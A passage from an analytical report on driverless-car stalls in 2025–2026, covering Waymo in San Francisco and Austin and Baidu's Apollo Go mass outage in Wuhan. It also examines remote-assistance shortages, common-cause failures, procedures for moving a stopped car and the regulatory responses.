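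Three weeks later Waymo published the number anyway, while reserving its right to withhold similar data in future. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of about two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Several later accounts reported the number of stoppages as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026), for example, referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

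Waymo added that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stoppages. It also cautioned that some were caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary events such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, rather than by dark signals. This is fair, though the stationary vehicle may often have been another Waymo car. If every stoppage had occurred at a dark signal, there would have been roughly one for every four or five successful crossings. The true rate is lower, but Waymo has not given it.

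The duration of the stops is also unknown. A three-minute stop counts the same as a fifty-minute one. The detailed reports went to the CPUC under a claim of confidentiality, so the city could not see them. When supervisors asked in March how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to say, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

The sources nearly agree on how many cars people had to move. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. SFCTA gave a total of at least 63, and SFMTA inferred up to 64 from Waymo's percentages. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way of traffic. The sources disagree on how many cars first responders moved. The city's records show at least four, which SFMTA thinks is a considerable undercount because crews do not stop to write reports during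 an emergency.

SFMTA found 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one car, and a fifth involved emergency services. In seven, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. These figures can't be compared directly with Waymo's 1,593, because they depend on someone having reported a location, but they show that the harm was spread over the city.

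The weakest part of Waymo's response was its hotline. Between about 3 and 8 pm, 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, while their centre was handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The company called the December outage a novel challenge, and it may have been one for the driving system, but the hotline had already failed in June.

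On 2 March 2026 a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held its hearing. Cooper took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes him as admitting that "we did not perform well". He could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges, and he would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software, a step the fire and emergency departments had both recommended. Supervisors pressed him on the company's roughly 70 remote assistants, some of them in the Philippines, for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars (discussed later, under remote assistance). From 1 July, a state law was due to require that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

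Other operators provide little basis for comparison. Tesla told the CPUC that its San Francisco cars had kept going, but those cars had a person in the driver's seat. Zoox, which was running a small, invitation-only driverless service, gave no answer at the January conference.

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, concluded that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to prove they can cope with large failures. Reuters reported their view in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, which Insurance Journal carried.

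### How far the mobile network was to blame

In the first days after the power cut, several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Axios reported that the outage had taken out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo said at the time that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*).

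The evidence since then points mainly to a shortage of staff. A car with no connection can't send a confirmation request, so the surge in requests means that many cars could still reach the control room. In its January filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests for the slow answers and did not mention the network. The 911 dispatchers also waited on hold, although their calls did not depend on the cars' data links. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too. None of the repairs the company has announced concerns the connection.

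The mobile network probably made some waits longer, and on a few streets it may have been the main cause. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing when and where its cars lost contact. It could also say whether they can connect to several mobile networks, as Cruise had planned for the Origin, or have some alternative to mobile service. Smith raised that question but had not put it to the company. Waymo's staff could evidently reach most of their cars, unlike Cruise's staff in June 2022, but there were too few staff to answer in time.

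### 4 July 2026

On Independence Day more than 100,000 people gathered around the Golden Gate Bridge to watch fireworks launched from it. Officials had closed the bridge, and traffic built up in the Presidio, the large park at its southern end. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo cars had struggled with the growing crowds and traffic before the show began. By the end of the show they were stuck in traffic lanes, blocking key streets and trapping shuttle buses the city had provided, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

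Some of the cars ran out of battery and had to be towed. Others that still had charge blocked the road or got stuck in a roundabout, according to bystanders' posts and videos described in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. Dave Guingona, who was caught in the traffic for two hours, saw people get out of their cars to shout at empty vehicles. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. It said it had worked with the city's emergency operations centre and that its roadside team had moved quickly to clear the cars.

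Nobody has published an agreed count of the vehicles involved. Waymo said there were "several", and Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the number at around a dozen. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported "dozens" and also quoted a witness who saw about 20. KQED reported that more than 30 had become stuck in the only parking area for the show and had blocked it for hours. These figures may all be honest, because each observer saw only part of the area and could not tell from the pavement whether a car had a flat battery, had stopped because its software could not find a way to proceed, or was in the same jam as everyone else.

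A flat battery is a surprising failure for a robotaxi because the car has plenty of warning. A stationary electric car uses little energy, but a driverless one has to keep its sensors and computers running. A human taxi driver who saw the charge falling would turn round or park long before it ran out. Waymo has not said how much charge the cars had when they entered the area, or whether they tried to find somewhere to stop while they could still move. They may have had nowhere to stop, with traffic gridlocked and every kerb taken. Once the battery is empty, remote assistance can't move the car. It needs roadside retrieval, and the tow truck has to get through a traffic jam that the stranded car is making worse.

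At the junction of Lake and Arguello streets, just outside the Presidio, a disabled Waymo car held up a line of other Waymo cars, none of which went round it. Human drivers joined the back of the line, thinking it was ordinary traffic. "They were slowly figuring out that the Waymos weren't moving", a resident, Andy Nikolaeff, told the Chronicle, as relayed by SFist (2026). The drivers then overtook the stopped cars one at a time, and the queue stretched back into the park.

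Human drivers behind a stationary car decide at different moments whether it is waiting or stuck, so eventually one pulls out and the rest follow. Cars running the same software in much the same situation are likely to classify the stationary car the same way and all stay put. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Cruise had given a similar explanation for the North Beach jam of 2023.

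That night, some Waymo cars stopped too readily in the Presidio, but others did not stop for fireworks in the road. One with passengers turned through a junction in North Beach and ran over a lit firework, and an empty one in another neighbourhood drove into a firework and caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

### Which of the December repairs could have helped

The main fix did not address the problem in the Presidio. It marks a region as blacked out so that cars can cross dark signals without sending a request, but the accounts of 4 July describe crowds, closures and gridlock and don't mention a power cut. The alarm, at least as Waymo described it in January, didn't fit either, because it responds to a rise in requests about dead traffic lights. An alarm for any unusual rise in requests, or for many cars standing still in one place, would have covered both events.

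Extra staff and a triage system could have helped the cars that were waiting for advice, provided the advice could reach them. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, so a network failure is a more likely cause in July than in December, though there is no direct evidence that any Waymo car lost its connection. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help, and that there are too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once. More remote staff would not have helped a car whose battery had died.

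Better contact with the city should have been the most useful change, since Waymo named unplanned road closures as one of the causes. Waymo said that it did work with the emergency operations centre. But when closures are reported by phone, cars may already be in the closed street by the time someone makes the call. The direct connection for "avoid the area" messages, which Cooper would not commit to in March, would be faster. Waymo could also have kept empty cars out of the Presidio that evening without waiting for a message, because the fireworks and the crowd were expected. Limiting how many of its cars could enter, or requiring any car below a certain battery charge to leave, would have prevented much of the trouble. A Waymo spokesperson said that its cars had done well at other big events, citing the NBA All-Star Weekend and the World Cup.

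According to EVwire, Lurie's letter asked the state to make operators show that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute their service in an emergency, share live data with local agencies and prove in tests that they are ready for major events. A federal bill announced later that month would add emergency response plans and a way for officials to close areas to driverless vehicles, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

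None of the announced fixes deals with cars that queue behind one another. Smith had raised this problem soon after the blackout, and an operator is better placed to solve it than any human driver. The motorists behind the first car at Lake and Arguello had to work out that it was not going to move. If that car could still report its state, or had dropped off the network, Waymo had the information to tell the cars behind it to go round.

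## Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, a large city in central China. Some were in the middle lanes of elevated expressways, with fast traffic on both sides, whereas the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco were on city streets, where a passenger could usually get out and walk away.

### The evening of 31 March

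Wuhan police said that calls about blocked roads began at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars had probably stopped a little earlier, judging by two passengers' accounts in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A woman surnamed Zhou got in at around 8:30, and her car stopped after more than ten minutes. A man surnamed Lu said at about 10:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours.

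The number of cars is approximate. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that Reuters took the figure of at least 100 from a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, attributed "more than 100" to the police statement. A commentary on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100 and said the cars were on main roads, including the second and third ring roads.

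Wuhan's ring roads are elevated and have no traffic lights. Lu's car stood in the middle of the Third Ring Road while large trucks passed on either side. Police officers, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, got the passengers out and towed the vehicles away. They had everyone out by the early hours of 1 April, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

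### Getting help and getting out

One passenger's car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in about five minutes, with a request to stay inside and keep the seat belt fastened. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, said that staff were on their way and offered a refund. The door opened normally and the passenger left. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a repost of a Chinese press article, quotes this account from Red Star News.

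Lu had much more trouble. His video shows the system repeatedly cutting off his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. He finally reached an agent through the ordinary customer hotline, and the agent promised to send a specialist. When nobody had come after nearly an hour, he called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 pm and took Lu off the road. The app had continued to show his trip as active. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026, Jiemian News) reports that an automated message played in the car about half an hour after it stopped, giving a "network issue" as the cause.

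Zhou tried the in-car contact and the app for a long time before an agent answered and promised to send a specialist. After an hour and a half no specialist had come, and passing traffic police rescued her. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported another account, in which a passenger called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone picked up.

Passengers gave mixed accounts of the SOS buttons, which TechNode reported had failed. One button worked within seconds, but other passengers got through late or not at all. A shortage of agents would explain most of this, though a network fault could also have cut off calls. An Apollo Go representative told reporters that they knew of no widespread malfunction and needed a vehicle number to look into a problem. Front-line staff were apparently still treating each stop as a separate breakdown.

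The traffic officer in The Paper's video said that the doors could open but that some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Being able to open the doors was little help to passengers stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. The advice to stay belted in was sensible for a five-minute wait but much worse for a two-hour one, because it kept people in a stationary car that other traffic could hit. The false estimate also did harm, because Lu waited nearly an hour for the specialist before calling the police. He might have called much sooner if the screen had shown that no arrival time was available.

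Apollo Go offered him free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers. Another passenger, who had been too frightened to leave a car stopped on an elevated road, got a half-price coupon, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). Zhou said the company charged her the full fare.

### Collisions and the size of the fleet

Police said that nobody was injured and that passengers got out safely, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. That doesn't rule out collisions, and Wang described online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis. TechNode also reported multiple rear-end collisions. The Spanish news agency EFE later wrote that there were no accidents, in Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the videos, and EFE may have loosely paraphrased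 the police statement about injuries. The authorities have not published the number of collisions.

Sources also disagree about how many robotaxis Baidu had in Wuhan. The Associated Press reported "hundreds" there and more than 1,000 across the company, mostly in China. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) put more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone. One hundred stopped cars would be a tenth of a fleet of 1,000 but a quarter of a fleet of 400. Either way, most of the fleet is unaccounted for. The other cars may have been parked, stopped where nobody complained, or not had the fault.

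### What is known about the cause

Citing a preliminary investigation, the police called it a "system failure" and did not elaborate. The phrase could cover a crashed server, a lost data link or a bad software update.

The evidence for a network fault comes mainly from Apollo Go's customer service. One agent gave that explanation to the passenger who pressed the SOS button, the automated voice in Lu's car gave it too, and EVMagz reported that representatives told local media about "network abnormalities". These are first-hand company sources, but they are weak because a hotline agent may be reading from a script and another representative was unaware of any widespread fault.

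Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that so many simultaneous stops more likely came from a communication failure between the cars and the company's backend than from the driving software. That is a reasonable guess from outside the company, but a faulty update sent to many cars at once could also stop them together.

Later articles presented the guess as fact. The July commentary on 凤凰网 stated that the cars stopped in place because they had lost contact with the cloud, and a news item on the same portal in August called the incident a cloud system fault. Neither named a source. FintecDaily also referred to a cloud failure, while noting in the same sentence that Apollo Go had never disclosed the cause.

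On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the authorities would publish their findings and corrective measures. On 23 July Bloomberg reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and FintecDaily reported that the company had made no disclosure by early September. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, did not explain the March incident in his statements for the next two quarterly results. In the first-quarter results, published in May, he praised Apollo Go's growth in driverless rides (Baidu 2026). In the second-quarter results, he said that the service was "further strengthening its safety and operational capabilities" (Baidu 2026).

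A proper finding would have to explain odd details in Zhou's and Lu's accounts. Zhou said that her car kept reporting a problem and then suddenly stopped. If she has the order right, the car had some warning and still stopped on an elevated road. Lu told Jiemian that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. This suggests that the car still worked and was waiting for something from outside, although the Apollo Go driver who came with the police may have moved it manually.

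### Common-cause failure

Whatever the fault was, so many cars stopping in one evening suggests a common-cause failure, in which one fault stops many cars. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this differs from ordinary breakdowns.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and faults stop each car independently of the others, once every 10,000 hours on average. The fleet then has 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 stops an hour, or one every ten hours. If staff take half an hour to clear a car, two or more cars will be stopped at once only about 0.1 percent of the time, so one crew can nearly always cope.

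In this hypothetical case, the 1,000 cars never stop by themselves, but they all rely on one online service and stop if it fails. The service fails once in 10,000 hours, or roughly every 14 months. Each car still stops once in 10,000 hours on average, but now all 1,000 stop together. At half an hour per car, one crew would need 500 hours to clear them, and 50 crews would need ten hours.

A company or regulator that tracked only the average rate of stops would see no difference between these two fleets. The second fleet needs cars that can do without the service for a while, or a service divided into parts that do not fail together. An industry analyst told Jiemian that operators should re-examine their backups in the cars, the backend and the links between them. Backups only work if they are independent, since two servers that receive the same faulty update will fail in the same way.

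Individual Apollo Go cars had stopped on Wuhan's roads before. By July 2024 residents had left 324 messages about the service on the city's public message board, according to Moomoo. Some complained of cars that sat still at green lights or stopped halfway through a turn. Officials in one district replied that the car involved was being tested and that traffic police would regularly raise such problems with the company. That may be adequate for occasional stops, but it does little to prepare a city for 100 stops in one evening.

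Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that the outage showed driverless technology could "still go wrong in completely new ways", according to The Next Web. He is right when the comparison is with human driving, but Cruise's robotaxis had a similar stall in June 2022. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) described reliance on centralised cloud systems as a general weakness of robotaxis.

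### Why a cautious stop became dangerous

Stopping when the data link or a self-check fails is a defensible rule for a single car, because the operator may be unable to see or help it and its sensors may be unreliable. Other drivers can see its hazard lights and steer round it until staff arrive. An industry insider told The Paper that the Wuhan cars had probably triggered a safety self-check, and compared their behaviour with that of Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. However, most of the stopped Waymo cars later drove on by themselves.

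The Wuhan cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking. That may well have been their emergency protocol, although The Next Web wrote that they "did not activate an emergency protocol".

The rule works only if the stop is short and few other cars have stopped nearby. When 100 cars stop, drivers have to avoid each one at speed, and tow trucks have to get through the queues that form behind them. The same staff have to answer every passenger and reach every car. If the fault was in the data link, the operator also lost its quickest way of moving the cars.

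On a fast road, the length of the stop can change which choice is safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car could reach the next exit in two minutes without supervision, but would otherwise stand in a live lane for two hours. Stopping would expose it to danger for 60 times as long, so it would be safer only if driving on were more than 60 times as dangerous per minute. That may be true of a car that has lost its forward sensors, but it is much less plausible for a car that has lost only its connection and whose sensors still work.

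Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside. A pull-over rule would need to account for the whole fleet, though, because 100 cars trying to pull over on the same few roads could get in one another's way.

### The halt to new permits

On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles (published in The Straits Times as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Its unnamed sources said that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Earlier that month, three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects. The agencies wanted local governments to carry out full reviews and monitor safety more closely.

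The halt did not stop services already running elsewhere. Pony.ai and WeRide, which compete with Baidu, said their robotaxis were operating normally. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, and the ministries did not respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

China had also paused permits over Apollo Go in late 2024, for several months, after Wuhan residents protested that the service would take taxi drivers' jobs. The 2026 halt was a response to a technical failure, but it also applied to companies whose cars had kept running. Regulators may have feared that other fleets depended on similar shared systems, but they have not published their reasoning.

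Press reports suggest that the general halt is over. Bloomberg reported on 23 July that permits were gradually resuming in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, The Straits Times, 2026). One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Bloomberg's report also relied on unnamed sources and did not list the cities still waiting.

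### Wuhan's return and the later conditions

Baidu's own service in Wuhan took longer to resume. Customer service confirmed on 1 April that every Apollo Go car in the city had stopped taking bookings, although customer service told Jiemian that operations had resumed. In June the app still listed Wuhan as open but showed no available cars, and residents found rows of Apollo Go cars under covers in a car park. By then Apollo Go was running normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, according to 王.

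Residents began to see the cars, some with safety drivers, on Wuhan's streets again in early July. By 3 August people could book rides in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily described this as a cautious partial restart that avoided the busy centre. Users in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time and got no car.

Cars that returned to service in other cities carried a new safety card showing where the emergency door release and escape hammer were. These would help a passenger whose door had jammed, but most passengers in Wuhan had working doors and could not safely step onto the road.

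A mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems reached its final draft on 16 June. According to 王's summary, the standard allows remote assistance, but the system must not depend on it to perform the driving task. If communication becomes unreliable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle must handle the situation with its own equipment, for example by making a safe stop. Regulators had issued a draft for comment in February, before the outage, so the standard was not simply a response to it.

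It is unclear whether this rule would have prevented what happened in Wuhan. 王 interpreted it as forbidding a car to stall just because it cannot reach the backend. But a car that stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights has also handled the lost link with its own equipment. The rule's effect will depend on whether the middle lane of an expressway counts as a safe place to stop, either under the standard or in the judgment of the officials who apply it.

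China's legislature began its first review of a revised road traffic law on 25 August. Under the draft, a self-driving car would have to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules and be registered before using public roads. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, and a company that blamed something else would have to prove it. Operating logs would therefore become important evidence. FintecDaily's summary does not mention a duty to publish the cause of a fleet-wide stop.

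A week before that review began, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app. The notice says that the technology is still being tested and validated, that known risks include network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts, and that anyone who books a ride accepts these risks voluntarily. Baidu has still not said publicly whether any of these problems stopped its cars on 31 March.

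## Single cars that stall: Austin, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2026

The stalls in San Francisco and Wuhan were serious mainly because so many cars stopped at once. A single car can also do harm if it stops in front of an ambulance, as one did in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. No power cut or fleet-wide fault explained that stop.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

At about 2 am on Sunday 1 March, a gunman opened fire at a bar on West Sixth Street, in Austin's nightlife district, killing three people and injuring 15 others, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). About eight minutes into the emergency response, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of nearby Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, gave that timing to a joint meeting of two city council committees on 29 April, The Austin Chronicle reported.

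In a statement carried by FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Waymo said the car was approaching a passenger's pickup point when it found the road blocked and began a U-turn. Another ambulance then appeared, so the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer". A video by Matthew Turnage, who seems to have been the waiting passenger, shows the car stopped sideways across the road as the ambulance approaches with its lights flashing.

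Waymo's account and the video are compatible. Staying still for an ambulance gives it room to pass if the car is at the kerb, but blocks the street if the car is halfway through a U-turn. The Waymo car had somewhere to go, because it ended up in a nearby parking garage.

Nobody has published exactly how long the car was stopped. Turnage, a witness, estimated that it blocked emergency vehicles "for a couple of minutes", according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, put it at more than a minute, based on bystander footage. Waymo knows when the car stopped and when it moved, but its public statement gave neither time.

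Accounts also differ on who moved the car. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) described an officer talking to the company through the car's speaker for at least a minute before the car drove off, which could mean that Waymo's staff had directed it to leave. Two days later, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that the officer had got in and driven it. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* also reports that the officer drove the car away, after speaking to the company. This version is more likely, and it fits Waymo's procedure, which requires a staff member to release the controls before anyone can drive.

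The ambulance service played down the delay at first. Its spokesperson, Christa Stedman, told Axios that the officer had moved the car quickly so that crews could proceed. But Patterson told the committees that the ambulance had to take another route, and Natario said the video showed the ambulance turning round. The service's chief, Robert Luckritz, did not believe that the blockage had affected any patient. He said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, but that was the time for the first arrival, not the blocked ambulance. His stronger point was that more than 20 ambulances and other units responded, so losing one for a few minutes mattered less. The same delay would have mattered more to a patient waiting for the only ambulance in the area.

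### Hand signals

A second blockage that night received less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars stood in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe streets, and ambulances backed up behind them. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, told the April meeting that firefighters and police had tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

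Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) says that the company's cars are designed to follow responders' usual instructions. But Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the same meeting that his department had seen driverless cars struggle with people directing traffic since July 2023, and that the cars obeyed traffic lights more than they obeyed officers. Police in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco made similar complaints when PERF, a police research organisation, interviewed them along with Austin's police. They also reported that cars struggled with irregular street closures and sometimes blocked traffic while picking up or dropping off passengers.

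One rule in Waymo's guide could make the problem worse. If a police car behind a Waymo car flashes its lights, the Waymo car should pull over and stay there until the traffic stop ends. Waymo's staff can ask the officer whether it may continue. But an officer at an emergency scene may pull up with the same flashing lights and want the car to leave. It is not known whether any of the Austin cars mistook an emergency response for a traffic stop.

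Austin expects robotaxi companies to draw a geofence, a virtual line that their cars will not cross, about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from a major emergency. Patterson said that the one on 1 March was "significantly smaller", and city staff said that it was not set up quickly. A faster geofence might have kept the cars away, but any geofence takes time to set up, and the car on Nueces Street was in the way within minutes of the first emergency call.

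Five council members wrote to Waymo in March about the blocked ambulance and invited the company to a council meeting, FOX 7 Austin reported. Nobody from Waymo attended the April meeting. The company told the Chronicle that it had answered all questions about the event and given officials a detailed, confidential account, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The public doesn't know what those improvements are.

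By that meeting, Austin had logged 248 reports about driverless vehicles since 2023. The city does not verify them, and they cover collisions, near misses and ignored police directions as well as stalls, so they can't be used to calculate how often the vehicles block roads.

Federal officials concluded that the problem went beyond one city. On 8 July Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders (NHTSA, 2026). He listed cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and cars that had driven into emergency scenes (a separate failure, discussed later). He did not name a company or give a count. He rejected a common defence, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when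 a system falls short of what its job requires even though no part has broken. He promised to meet developers by the end of the month. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that the administration was loosening its rules on driverless vehicles at the same time.

### A right turn and a green light

Other stalls in 2026 did not involve an emergency. In early March, residents of Culver City, a city in Los Angeles County, complained that Waymo cars kept getting stuck while turning right at Washington and Robertson boulevards. Drivers behind had to change lanes to get past. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* drew on interviews with residents, their videos from several days and a visit to the junction on 4 March. It does not include the number of stalls or how long they lasted. Waymo did not reply to the station.

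The cause is unknown. FOX 11 suggested the shape of the kerb, the flow of pedestrians, the timing of the lights or a wider software bug, and some residents blamed the road layout. A random hardware fault would be unlikely to disable car after car at the same corner, so the software the cars share probably mishandled something about the junction. A local driver who got stuck there would do something different the next day, but the whole fleet can keep making the same mistake until Waymo notices it and changes the software or the route. Each stall may look trivial to the remote assistant who clears it, so Waymo would need to compare requests by location to spot the pattern.

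The other everyday case comes from one driver's account. On 20 May, a TikTok user called Emily posted a 91-second video of herself stuck behind two Waymo cars that did not move when the light turned green. Wilson (2026), in *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move*, reported that she sat through ten green lights before calling 911 and was stuck for 50 minutes. By June, more than 4.3 million people had watched the video.

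It is fairly certain that a stall happened, but its length is uncertain. The video lasts 91 seconds, so it cannot confirm a 50-minute wait. City traffic lights usually complete a cycle in a minute or two, so ten cycles would normally take 10 to 20 minutes. She may have called the police after ten cycles and then waited another half an hour, or one of the numbers may be inaccurate. If one car was behind the other, the second may simply have been queueing, as Waymo cars did outside the Presidio in July.

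Calling 911 was understandable for someone who could not tell whether anyone at Waymo knew about the cars. FOX 11 advised drivers in Culver City to report a dangerous stall to the local police or to Waymo's support line. Either way, the driver behind the car has to report it, and if she calls the police, an officer may have to deal with it.

### How an officer moves a stopped Waymo car

The procedure depends on the vehicle. Waymo's 2025 guide covers the Jaguar I-PACE, an ordinary electric car with driving sensors added. It has a steering wheel and pedals, so a police officer or firefighter can drive it once the automated system has let go. The steps are roughly these:

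1. **Contact Waymo.** The officer calls a 24-hour hotline or scans a QR code on a front side window, then gives their agency and the car's number plate and location. From inside the car, pressing any of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel starts a voice call. Despite their name, the buttons do not switch off the driving system by themselves.
2. **Get in.** Waymo's staff can unlock the doors and lower the windows remotely. If the situation is too urgent to wait, the guide tells responders to break a window.
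3. **Keep the car still.** It will not drive itself while a door is open. The officer can't simply put it in park, because the gear selector and parking brake do not respond to a person in autonomous mode.
4. **Ask for manual mode.** A Waymo employee may check the officer's identity and then authorises the change. The officer can test whether it has worked by trying to shift gear.
5. **Drive it out of the way.** If nobody can drive the car, a flatbed truck should carry it, since towing it on its own wheels can cause serious damage.

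If responders cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, they may use "appropriate means" to get the car off the road, though Waymo warns that this will probably damage the sensors. Those means presumably include pushing the car with another vehicle.

The third step involves a trade-off, because an open door keeps the car from driving off beside the officer but also keeps it from leaving by itself, even if remote assistance has just found it a path. An officer who only wants the street clear may do better to leave the doors shut and talk to Waymo first.

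The slowest part is likely to be the call. Waymo has a good reason to control manual mode, since otherwise anyone who got into a robotaxi could drive it away. But every normal route to the steering wheel then depends on a Waymo employee answering. The procedure would take a minute or two on a quiet night and might not start at all during a surge like the one in December 2025. (A later section deals with the legal deadlines for answering.)

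Officers also have to remember the procedure. Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a short bulletin, gives the hotline number and explains how to request manual mode, but the full guide is in the watch commander's office, where it is no help to an officer standing in a junction with traffic building up. Waymo has published a separate guide for another of its vehicles, the Ojai, and PERF's interviewees complained that vehicles and procedures differ between companies. A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, so nobody can get in and drive it.

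### Who should do the work

San Francisco officials object to Waymo relying on the city's emergency crews to recover its cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the March 2026 hearing on the December power cut that responders had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles, which we do not think is tenable", The Voice of San Francisco reported. She was concerned that an officer moving a robotaxi would be late to help someone whose life was in danger. Paige Ellis, a council member in Austin, made the same complaint about the time police and ambulance crews had spent on the phone to Waymo during the shooting.

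At the hearing, Waymo's representatives acknowledged that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA. Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders* reports that a spokesperson said in a statement afterwards that Waymo had added manual disengagement because responders asked for it and did not intend it to become the usual solution. The spokesperson said the cars would try to move by themselves whenever possible.

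Waymo also reports that it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. It has launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association. The course covers traffic stops, crashes and emergency responses, according to Police1. Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, told Waymo's staff that they still seemed to expect responders to do roadside assistance and were only offering to train them to do it better.

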